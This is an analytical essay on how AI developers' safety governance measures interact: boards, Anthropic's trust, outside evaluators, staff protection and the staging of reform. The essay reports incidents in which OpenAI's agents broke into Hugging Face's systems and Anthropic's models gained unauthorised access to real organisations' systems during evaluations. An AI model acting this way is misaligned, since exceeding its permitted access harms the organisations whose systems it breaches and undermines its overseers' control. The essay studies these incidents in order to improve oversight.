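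The best defence of a simple sum is that nobody has measured the interactions that a more elaborate score would need. Sixty-five criteria make 2,080 pairs, and Stelling and colleagues had twelve companies and no measure of how safely any of them behaved. They could only have guessed at the interaction weights, often without knowing whether a pair were complements or substitutes. A sum sets all the interaction weights to zero, which is also a guess, but one that every reader can see. If some pairs reinforce each other and others duplicate each other, the errors will partly cancel out. If safety levers are mostly complements, the errors are all in the same direction, and the sum gives too much credit to companies that have one or two levers and little to support them.

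### What a weighted sum assumes

Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for board oversight because its framework gives the final decision on risk to the board or its risk committee, but 10% for reporting on risk to senior management and the board. OpenAI also scored 90% for board oversight, but 75% for reporting. Both companies received 2.25 points for board oversight, even though OpenAI's directors could expect to learn much more about what they were overseeing.

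Naver's total was only 10%, which hardly makes it look good, and its separate marks show what is missing. This is a reason to distinguish scoring levers one at a time from adding up the scores. Anyone who distrusts the total can combine the published marks under another rule, such as one that limits the credit for a lever whose complement is absent.

Stelling and colleagues sometimes depart from simple addition. For security measures and for safeguards against misuse, they gave each company the higher of two marks, one for its own measures and one for third-party verification. This treats the two as substitutes, since verification does not raise the mark of a company that already scores higher on its own measures. The rule made no difference in practice, because no company scored better on verification than on its own measures. Elsewhere they scored a combination directly, with a criterion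 for whether companies had matched each danger threshold with safeguards strong enough to keep the risk tolerable. But Naver's credit for its board committee did not depend on the quality of the reports the committee would receive.

The marks also measure commitments rather than conduct. Stelling and colleagues say that the marks may be too low for a company that does more than it writes down and too high for one that does less. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. The marks don't measure quality either, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find anything. The Future of Life Institute has a similar problem because it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Only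 five of the nine companies answered its survey.

Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot tell which companies they have underrated and which overrated. Auditing therefore affects how much readers can trust all the other scores, but internal and external audit together can add at most 5 points to a company's total. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

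## The case that one strong lever can do most of the work

Anyone who thinks outside auditing keeps a company honest would find 5 points out of 100 far too few for it. On this view, one strong enough lever can provide most of the safety a company will ever get. For that to be true, the lever has to achieve a lot by itself, and the others have to be close substitutes for it.

### Two reviewers, either of whom can stop a release

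Suppose two reviewers examine every dangerous release, and either can stop it. Each catches 60% of the problems, and their mistakes are unrelated. One reviewer misses 40%, and the other catches 60% of those, so the share they catch together is

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.84

The second reviewer adds 24 percentage points, whereas the same person would add 60 at a company that had no reviewer. A third reviewer of equal skill would add only 9.6. Each reviewer adds less than the one before because one success is enough, unlike in the four-step chain, where every step had to succeed and each lever therefore made the next more valuable.

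| Share the existing safeguard catches | What a 60% safeguard adds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60 points |
| 30% | 42 points |
| 60% | 24 points |
| 90% | 6 points |

These figures change if the reviewers' mistakes are related. Two reviewers who read the same test report and reason alike will miss the same 40%, so the second adds nothing. If they look for entirely different things, they might catch everything between them, but the second would still add only 40 points, less than the 60 they would catch alone. When either of two safeguards can stop a release alone, the second can never add more than it would have caught by itself.

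Whether a company should stop at one reviewer depends on the cost. If each reviewer costs as much as the company would gain from a 30-point improvement, one reviewer leaves it 30 points ahead and two leave it 24 ahead. The public might judge differently, because the second reviewer cuts the dangerous releases that get through from 40 in 100 to 16, the same proportional cut as the first. If each of those releases could kill many people, the second reviewer is well worth having, even as a substitute for the first.

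### Evidence from ordinary companies

Researchers have found signs that ordinary companies substitute one way of controlling managers for another. In *Boards of Directors and Substitution Effects of Alternative Governance Mechanisms* (1995), Rediker and Seth studied American bank holding companies. They reasoned that outside directors, large outside shareholders and managers' own shareholdings all address the risk that managers will neglect the owners' interests, so a company with plenty of one should need less of the others. The banks' arrangements broadly fitted this prediction.

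The study is better evidence about which mechanisms companies adopt than about how well those mechanisms work. Founders with large stakes may dislike outside directors, in which case companies would seldom have both, even if the two worked well together. Bank holding companies also have government supervisors, so the result applies mostly to how internal controls trade off when strong external oversight is already in place.

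Later tests looked at company performance. In 1996 Agrawal and Knoeber compared seven control mechanisms across large American companies. Four appeared to matter when they examined each separately. Once they allowed for the mechanisms' influence on one another, only outside directors still had an effect, and it was negative. One explanation is that companies had already traded the mechanisms off against each other until more of any one would not have helped. In 2005, by contrast, Cremers and Nair found that exposure to takeovers went with higher share returns only at companies that also had large shareholders, which makes those two mechanisms complements.

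These mechanisms serve owners, who mostly want the same thing. A safety lever has to serve people who own no part of the company, so who controls it matters more.

### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

The power to choose directors is one candidate for the strong lever. Anthropic, which became a public company on 19 November 2026, has built its structure around this power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes how the company divides votes among five classes of stock.

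| Holder | Stock | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Class T, one share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a company they own | Class F, one share | 50.1% of votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Class E | Votes on a few limited matters |
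| Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Class A | One vote per share, never more than 49.9% of the total |
| Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust has five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in the company, and its share has no expiry date. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders. The trust's relative power should therefore grow as founders leave.

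Until then, the trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of the filing, one of the four is a "designated" seat with special rules. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee.

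If the designated director sided with the three directors whom the founders elect, the four would form a majority. The trust could not remove the designated director without cause unless the committee or the employees agreed. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust or end it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the original terms, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. They call this a "failsafe" against the trustees. In June 2026, before the public filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. If that rule continues after the share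 offering and counts the founders' votes in the ordinary way, public investors could not use it without the founders, who hold just over half the votes, and the founders could not use it alone.

Outside shareholders would find it harder to defend the trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing to enforce the trust's terms, and must keep that stake throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, such a stake would probably cost around $100 billion. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce the terms, but the last two are the parties an outside shareholder would most likely want to restrain.

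### Whether choosing directors brings the other levers with it

The case for this lever is that whoever appoints the directors can use the board to obtain all the others. A board can dismiss the chief executive, create a veto, set a safety budget, have the auditors report to it directly and invite evaluators in. Replacing one obstructive executive could fix all four steps of the chain, and the threat of dismissal may be enough.

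Anthropic made a version of this argument when it announced the trust in 2023. It expected the board to make the important decisions, with a majority of directors accountable to the trust as well as to stockholders. The trust could then ensure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. To help them judge this, the trustees could request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, according to Morley and colleagues. The company could refuse some requests, such as those that would expose confidential customer information.

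The usual reply is that appointing people is a slow and indirect way to stop anything. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the share-offering document gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to learn of it in time to persuade or replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive before the release date.

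The trust has been slow to make even routine appointments. One of its four board seats fell vacant in May 2026, as loops notes, and the trust had still not filled it when Anthropic filed in late October. This slowness makes the threat of removal less frightening, although the trustees may have had good reasons to search carefully.

The trust does have one direct power over releases. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on risk, but Sharma explains that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if the case for release relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger already posed by other companies' models. The power is narrow but well targeted, because a company in a race is always likely to find that argument attractive. It had to be written into the policy separately, since it did not follow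 from the right to elect directors.

The appointers must also want to use their power and know enough to use it well. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said that choosing five people for such a role was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In October the four serving trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The company picked the first trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors, but the 2023 terms required them to consult the directors and the chief executive first.

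OpenAI's nonprofit parent has more appointment power than Anthropic's trust because it can appoint and remove every director of the for-profit company. But many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Kolter serves only on the nonprofit's board. So does Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees at Anthropic, who joined in September and attends the for-profit's board meetings without a vote.

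Directors also need legal room to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In 2023 Anthropic said that this form allowed directors to consider the public but did not make them answer to it, which is why the company added the trust. By Anthropic's account, then, the legal form and the trust are complements. Cautious directors would have less legal protection at an ordinary company, and directors of a public benefit corporation have less reason to be cautious if shareholders choose them all. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

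The power to choose directors is probably best suited to slow problems. Trustees who think a testing team is underfunded have years to find directors who will fund it. But if a dangerous model is due out within days, they need someone else who can already veto its release. OpenAI's dismissal and rapid reinstatement of its chief executive in 2023 also suggest that even directors who act quickly may not get their way.

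### Supervision from outside the company

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had joined OpenAI's board hoping that the company's unusual structure might become a model for others, left after that episode. In a May 2024 essay for *The Economist*, they argued that AI companies' self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate them.

Their experience comes from one company, and they were parties to the dispute that shaped their view. The argument still has force without that experience. Inside a company, the person with the veto, the auditors and often the directors depend on people who gain from a release. If commercial pressure sways one of them, it may well sway the rest. Another internal reviewer would then catch almost nothing new, as when two reviewers miss the same 40% of problems. An outsider who does not depend on the company is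 more likely to fail for different reasons, and so to catch some of the problems insiders miss.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. In October Anthropic announced its arrangement with six people from METR, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

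OpenAI's pilot followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems and their risks. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
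| Publication | No company veto over reports | Independent, but the company can request a delay |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Even narrow redactions can remove a lot. Readers of METR's November assessment of Anthropic learned what METR believed, but the redactions limited their ability to check its reasons.

Evaluators who cannot stop a release may still prompt others to act by publishing their findings. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. OpenAI made that disclosure itself, but an evaluator's report could have the same effect. Publication could be a strong lever because it reaches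 customers, investors, legislators and rivals, who may be able to apply pressure that the evaluator cannot.

### What makes bank supervision work

Rosenbacke and colleagues think Anthropic's comparison with banking leaves out what makes banking supervision effective. The bank does not pay its supervisor directly, so it cannot stop paying when it dislikes a finding. The supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and everyone knows the next step in advance. The final steps can include freezing a product, blocking a dividend or requiring the bank to raise more capital. They argue that an evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to publish has none of these protections or powers, and is really an auditor.

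The parts of this system reinforce one another. By their account, bank supervisors use the mild measures a thousand times for every use of the most severe one. A bank takes a warning seriously because it believes an order could follow. If the supervisor couldn't give orders, the warning would only be advice. And a supervisor whose salary depends on the bank might never issue the warning.

The leading example of one strong lever therefore combines at least three, plus the right to examine the bank's records. Someone who favors bundles could reasonably cite it as support. The two camps might still disagree about how to put the levers in place. A legislature can create a supervisor with money, access and powers in one law, whereas a company adding internal levers one by one may give up halfway. Someone deciding what to campaign for can therefore treat a bundle enacted in one law as a single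 reform.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose setting up the supervisor by contract first, with legislation to follow. AI developers would pay into a pooled fund controlled by an independent body, so no developer would pay its own supervisors. Someone who does not report to the chief executive would be able to stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set level of capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

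Their precedent is the New York clearing house, which banks ran before the United States had a central bank. When rumours spread about a member, the clearing house examined that bank and published its findings, and it suspended or expelled members that failed. This counts against the view that companies cannot govern themselves, because the banks governed one another. But expulsion hurt because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments among themselves. AI developers have no comparable body that could expel them, so unless the contract included its own penalty, a developer could leave when supervision became inconvenient.

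The claim that supervision needs all three features is stronger than the evidence for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which signed off Enron's accounts while Enron paid it millions, and the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft before two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show that dependence is dangerous. But companies everywhere pay their own auditors, and most audits do not end like Enron's, so an evaluator without independent funding is probably still useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that neither their examples nor governance theory shows the proposed measures will work.

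Having all three features is not enough either. The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A supervisor must also recognise a problem in time. OpenAI's own engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider with full access and the power to halt the tests would have had little reason to do so before the audit, unless they understood the traffic better than the engineers did. A team with no other job might have understood it sooner, but that benefit would come from having independent staff and time. The power to halt tests would help only once someone had recognised the danger.

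### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR also relied on people inside OpenAI. The company had asked it to independently audit the Hugging Face incident, and Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, was METR's technical point of contact. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation of the incident, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

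Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports both accounts. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations but did not give specifics. It did not link the dismissals to communication with METR or to the incident.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it.

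In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They wrote that the abrupt dismissals were discouraging colleagues from speaking openly, and they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside auditors.

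People outside OpenAI cannot tell from this whether it punished staff for helping an evaluator. A company has to be able to dismiss staff who misuse confidential information, and someone whose job is to talk to outsiders has more chances both to break the rules and to annoy managers. OpenAI kept working with METR, one of the four organisations in the November pilot. The pilot's terms appeared narrower than the access Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused this.

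Whatever the reasons were, the episode reveals a weakness. OpenAI could remove METR's main technical contact without METR's agreement or a public explanation. Other employees had to guess what had been permissible, and a cautious one might now answer only what an evaluator asks. Evaluators will often not know to ask about a problem if they do not know it exists.

Staff protection adds less when evaluators can search internal messages, test results and code themselves, because they can find some of what frightened employees leave out. Evaluators who see only what falls within an agreed scope need employees to tell them what lies outside it. By that reasoning, staff protection should be worth more at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where METR can search internal material itself.

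## The case for starting with a single reform

A reformer at OpenAI would like the company to give evaluators more access and to protect the staff who talk to them, but the company may agree to only one of these this year. People who favour starting with a single reform would accept that one, because they think sets of reforms usually start with one reform and add others later.

Rosenbacke and colleagues plan their own programme this way, in three stages. In the first, a company publishes who can stop what, keeps a record of its important decisions, and reports how long each new system took to build and to check. A company can do all this alone, without slowing down or revealing what its models can do. The second stage is the contract for an outside supervisor, and the third is the law that would follow it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for the first stage now. They think the debate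 stalls because people try to settle too many details before anyone acts.

Their evidence that bundles grow this way is mostly historical.

### Fifty old safeguards

Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards that let one person say no or another check. Their list includes quarantine, the jury, the flight recorder and the Trial of the Pyx, in which a jury of goldsmiths tests the Royal Mint's coins, a practice on record since 1282. They coded each entry by whether it bears on who inside an organisation can say no, who outside it checks, and whether checking can keep up with building. They report that almost every safeguard began as one rule at one point, which one party adopted without waiting for the others. Further rules followed in response to what the first one revealed.

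The count of fifty is weaker evidence than it appears. The published codes show which question each safeguard addresses but not how it began, so readers cannot check the count. Some entries also fit the claim poorly. The list cites the Swedish constitution of 1809, which was a package of reforms, for both the ombudsman and the rule that a minister must countersign the king's decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the list illustrative. Three of the four researchers disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in decision records being the starting point.

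A more serious problem is that the list ranks safeguards by familiarity, and a rule that was soon abandoned is unlikely to be familiar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that societies tried 480 single rules, of which one in ten lasted, and four complete bundles, of which half lasted. Then 48 of the 50 lasting safeguards, or 96%, would have begun as single rules, even though a bundle was five times as likely to last. The list shows that a single rule can grow into something larger, but not how likely that is.

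This kind of growth also depends on surviving the failures that prompt it. Airlines gave the co-pilot's doubts more weight after the Tenerife collision of 1977, the deadliest accident in aviation history. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the older safeguards dealt with slower, mostly reversible risks. If a disaster shows an AI developer which safety lever it was missing, the developer may have no chance to add it.

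### Reform in stages

Economists argued over a similar choice when communist governments began to dismantle their planned economies. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) modelled a government that chooses how fast to reform and in what order, when nobody knows how well the reforms will work or who will gain. They found that a staged programme may be easier to start than one that changes everything at once, because people who fear the whole programme risk less by agreeing to one step. The government should then choose an order in which each reform builds support for the next.

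Reforming in stages may also encourage people to invest early, because they gain less by waiting to see what happens. In a working-paper version, Dewatripont and Roland add that this investment can make the reforms harder to reverse. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer might be customers who write the developer's published safety record into their contracts and would object if the developer stopped publishing it.

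The case for moving all at once rests on timing. Roland explains in *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* that supporters of "big bang" reform want to use a period when opposition is unusually weak to make changes that a later government will struggle to undo. An AI developer may have such a period after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Making only one small reform then would waste the opportunity if the company would have accepted four.

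Sometimes starting with a single reform may not be possible. In the model in *Economic reforms and political constraints*, organised groups can veto reforms that hurt them and nobody can make binding promises about the future, so only far-reaching reform has a chance of succeeding, even if it is costly. Research leads at an AI developer might likewise refuse to give up control of launches unless the sales team gave up its launch bonuses on the same day. By contrast, *On the speed of economic reform* reports simulations in which even a fairly small chance of later reversal favoured gradual reform.

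### Damage from stopping halfway

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, showed how a partial reform can leave an economy worse off than no reform. They studied a system like Russia's after 1988, in which producers could sell to private buyers at free prices but had to sell to state firms at state prices. Suppose a load of timber is worth 30 roubles to a state railway works and 15 to a private builder, and the state price is 10. The builder offers 12 and gets the timber because the railway works cannot legally outbid him, so the economy loses 15 roubles on every load. Shleifer and Vishny (1991) described the wider breakdown, in which enterprises hoarded materials and resold their output to better-paying customers, leaving factories further down the supply chain short.

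Central planning worked badly, but it had been coordinating deliveries, and the reform undermined it before markets could take over. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it set up a safety committee and therefore dropped an old rule that two senior engineers must approve every release. That rule is a crude check, but without it the company would have almost no check on releases until the committee had good information.

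China also reformed in pieces, starting at the end of 1978, and Lin, Cai and Li, in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, call it the most successful of the transition economies. They cite Murphy and colleagues among those who consider piecemeal reform self-defeating. That is a little unfair, since Murphy and colleagues used their model to explain why partial reform worked in China as well as why it failed in Russia. A common explanation for China's success is that it kept enforcing planned deliveries and freed only what firms produced beyond them. But the enforcement had serious gaps. *Corruption and Resource Allocation Under China's Dual Track System* uses records from 769 state firms to show that officials diverted underpriced goods to the market throughout the 1980s. China's economy therefore grew despite the predicted damage.

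A half-finished reform may also give some people a reason to keep it half finished. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, describes managers of state enterprises who bought subsidised oil and gas at home and sold it abroad at world prices. They did not want the old system back, but freeing domestic prices would have ended their profits. Bankers and local officials with similar advantages also tried to block further reform. Hellman grouped the post-communist countries by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business.

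| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 as a share of 1989 | Rise in income inequality from 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83% | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65% | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57% | 53% |
| Slow | 72% | 30% |

Countries that stopped partway lost more output than those that had barely begun. Hellman does not claim that partial reform caused this, and the advanced reformers had other advantages, such as being close to Western European markets. In his data, reforms also stalled much more often than they were reversed. Voters often threw out reforming governments, but the World Bank's reform scores for these countries fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, both times slightly.

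If an AI developer adopted an ineffective safety reform, the first to benefit would be executives who gained a reputation for caution and still launched on schedule. An outside evaluator whose standing depended on exclusive access might also prefer that arrangement to a public supervisor with stronger powers. These people would sincerely support the first reform and then resist the second. Dewatripont and Roland's advice on creating constituencies is sound only if the reformer can tell beforehand whether a reform's supporters will back or resist the next one.

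### The theory of the second best

Economists have a more general reason to distrust piecemeal improvement. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out the theory of the second best, which showed that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the others may make people worse off. In *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, Lipsey (2012) restates that the effect of any one policy change on welfare varies with the context. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem well beyond economics.

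The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz summarises the set-up as a list of features that can each vary continuously, with a measure V of how desirable each combination is. For a safety committee, let x be the quality of the information it receives, and let y be how far everyone else relies on it to catch dangerous releases. Both run from 0 to an ideal of 1. An invented formula for V might be

V = −(1 − x)² − (1 − y)² + 1.5(1 − x)(1 − y)

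The first two terms reduce V for each shortfall. The third offsets part of that reduction when information and reliance both fall short, because an uninformed committee does less harm if nobody relies on it. With no information and no reliance, V is −0.5. Raising reliance alone to its ideal level lowers V to −1. With both at their ideal levels, V is 0.

If the committee can never get information, the best level of reliance on it is 0.25, where V is about −0.44. A little reliance helps slightly, but full reliance is worse than none. A reformer who can secure only the committee should therefore want people to rely on it less than they would on a well-informed one.

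The harm comes entirely from the third term. If the levers were additive, that term would vanish and improving either one would always help. But complementary levers do not always do harm, since in the four-step chain a lone lever helped little but never made things worse. Interactions can also make the order of reform less important. *The Interaction and Sequencing of Policy Reforms* finds, in a model of a developing economy, that lower trade barriers and lower barriers to new firms are substitutes, so a country that has made one reform has less need of the other.

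Lipsey and Lancaster showed that a partial improvement can do harm, but they did not show that it usually does. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the ideal nor the second best is achievable, meeting the ideal conditions one at a time is the best policy under quite general assumptions. Lipsey disputes this. For safety levers, Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem is mainly a reason to ask how a particular reform might backfire before adopting it alone.

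### False assurance

Misplaced reliance is probably the most likely way. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain that organisations adopt structures that barely affect their work because they need the approval of outsiders, who expect certain departments and procedures. In one of their examples, which concerns safety, a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces them. Following every such rule closely might disrupt the work, so the organisation lets its daily routine diverge from its formal structure. Managers then avoid inspecting the work closely, because an inspection would expose the difference.

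According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies often accept an organisation's credentials at face value, which gives them a more stable relationship with it than inspection would. Meyer and Rowan expect this pattern to be strongest where results are hard to judge. For example, a buyer can inspect a car and sue its manufacturer, but a high school graduate is harder to discredit. Safety at an AI developer is also hard to judge, since a careful company and a lucky one can both go a year without a disaster.

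Meyer and Rowan proposed ways to test their theory but reported no tests. They also denied that the confidence these structures create is fraudulent, and suggested that it may encourage people to make things work behind the scenes. An engineer who believes in the safety committee, for example, might take more care over a report to it.

A safety reform that is ineffective on its own can reduce the pressure for the other reforms it needs to work. A regulator who sees a safety committee may decide to inspect another company instead. A legislator may drop a bill, and employees who were ready to resign in protest may wait another year.

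Rosenbacke and colleagues expect some of this to happen to their own proposal. They predict that every company will express support, that much of what companies publish will be fluent but impossible to check, and that people in the market will conclude that someone is handling the problem. Their remedy is to set the standard beforehand. An acceptable answer must contain a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has. An independent body would publish the names of companies that fall short. That body belongs to the second stage and does not exist yet, so journalists, investors and rivals would have to do this during the first stage.

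### The odds at which starting pays

Whether the risk of false assurance is worth taking depends on the chance of finishing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a completed bundle at some company would be worth 30 to the public. The first reform alone is worth 1 but costs 4 in false assurance, so if the company goes no further the public is left with −3. Let p be the chance that the company completes the bundle. Starting is better than doing nothing if

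30p − 3(1 − p) > 0

This simplifies to 33p > 3, so starting is worthwhile if the chance of completion is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the loss from false assurance is c instead of 4, where c is at least 1, the chance must exceed (c − 1)/(c + 29).

| Cost of false assurance | Chance of completion needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any above zero |
| 2 | 3% |
| 4 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 16 | 33% |
| 31 | 50% |

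If three more levers have to follow the first, each with the same chance of adoption once the previous one is in place, that chance must be about 45% for the company's odds of completing the bundle to reach the 1 in 11 threshold. At 40%, the company would complete the bundle only 6.4% of the time, and the reformer should hold back. This assumes that a company that stalls with two or three levers is no better off than one that stalls with one. If the second lever already did some good, worse odds would be acceptable.

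A reformer who refuses a single reform may still get the whole bundle later, perhaps through a law, so starting should often be compared with waiting rather than with no reform at all. Suppose the chance of getting the bundle by waiting is 20%, which makes waiting worth 0.2 × 30 = 6. If the first reform relieves the pressure for more and the chance of ever completing the bundle falls to 10%, starting is worth 33 × 0.1 − 3 = 0.3. Starting then passes the 1-in-11 test but is still a far worse choice than waiting. To match waiting, it would need a completion chance of about 27%, so the first reform would have to make the full bundle more likely.

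Nobody has measured these quantities at an AI developer. People may agree entirely about how levers interact and still disagree about whether to accept a single reform, only because their guesses about p differ.

### Choosing the first reform

By the same arithmetic, one quality to look for in a first reform is value on its own, which limits the loss if no other reform follows. If the lone reform were worth 4 instead of 1, its value would offset the harm from the false assurance it creates, and starting would beat doing nothing whatever the odds of further reform.

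A good first reform also makes the next one more likely, either by building support for it or by showing why the company needs it. METR's access to OpenAI did this unintentionally, when the dismissal of its main contact there drew attention to how little protection staff had when they dealt with METR. A published map of who can stop what might do the same if the company had to state in it that nobody outside the company can stop anything.

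Rosenbacke and colleagues also hope that publication will attract customers. Hospitals and banks have to defend the decisions they make with AI, so they should prefer a developer that can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that if customers do not ask for this evidence, the first company to publish will take on the burden and gain nothing.

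The reform must also last until the next one is adopted. For about four centuries the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. The office lost its power in 1983, and John Paul II went on to canonise more saints than any pope before him. Publishing has an advantage here because outsiders can see when a company stops.

A drawback of permanence is that if the bundle stalls, an ineffective lever that nobody can remove will go on reassuring people. Rosenbacke and colleagues want their independent body to dissolve, and to announce this publicly, if no company or fund has taken part within two years. A company could similarly adopt a lever that managers cannot quietly withdraw but that lapses, with a public notice, unless the next lever is in place by a set date. If that reduced the loss from a stalled start from 3 to 1, starting would be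 worthwhile at odds of 1 in 31.

Announcing the later steps may also help. Meyer and Rowan note that promising reform makes an organisation's present structure look illegitimate. They count this as a disadvantage for the organisation, but it is useful to a reformer. If a company describes its new committee as the first of four changes and gives dates for the other three, it will get less credit for the committee, and its critics will have a reason to keep watching.

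Publishing a list of who can stop which activities does fairly well by these standards. It achieves little alone, but it should also reassure people less than a more ambitious reform, provided the company has to disclose which activities nobody has the power to stop. A veto sounds much more decisive and would probably create more false assurance, although a determined holder could use it to demand the information needed to make it effective.

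## What studies of bundled practices have measured

No AI developer has published figures on how much one reform achieves without the others. Researchers have measured this in other industries, and some of the best figures come from steel mills.

### Thirty-six steel lines

*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) compared 36 steel finishing lines at 17 American companies. On each line, a crew of usually seven or eight feeds in coils of steel and welds them end to end so that the strip runs without a break. Because the lines make the same product on similar machines, differences in their results are more likely to reflect management than they would be across a mixed group of companies.

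For *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, Ichniowski and Shaw (1995) visited 45 of the roughly 60 US steel finishing lines of the type they studied. They stayed one to three days at each and interviewed managers, operators and union representatives. Thirty-six lines supplied operating records, totaling 2,190 monthly observations from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. The main outcome was uptime, the share of its scheduled hours that a line actually runs. Uptime averaged 91.9%, and the lowest monthly figure was 39.8%.

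The researchers scored each line on 26 practices, covering pay, hiring, teams, job security, job rotation, training and communication. They then divided the lines into four groups at natural gaps in the scores.

| System | What the lines had | Lines in January 1992 | Uptime compared with traditional lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | None of the main innovations | 6 | – (about 88%) |
| Limited | Regular communication between managers and workers, and teams in which few workers took part | 15 | +2.4 points |
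| Extensive | Regular training and wide participation in teams as well, with some of the other practices | 11 | +3.6 points |
| Full | All of these, plus incentive pay, careful hiring, job rotation and job security | 4 | +6.2 points |

These estimates account for differences in the lines' age, machinery and raw steel. Using one line's cost records, Ichniowski and Shaw estimated that moving from the traditional to the full system was worth about $173,000 a month, a figure they considered conservative.

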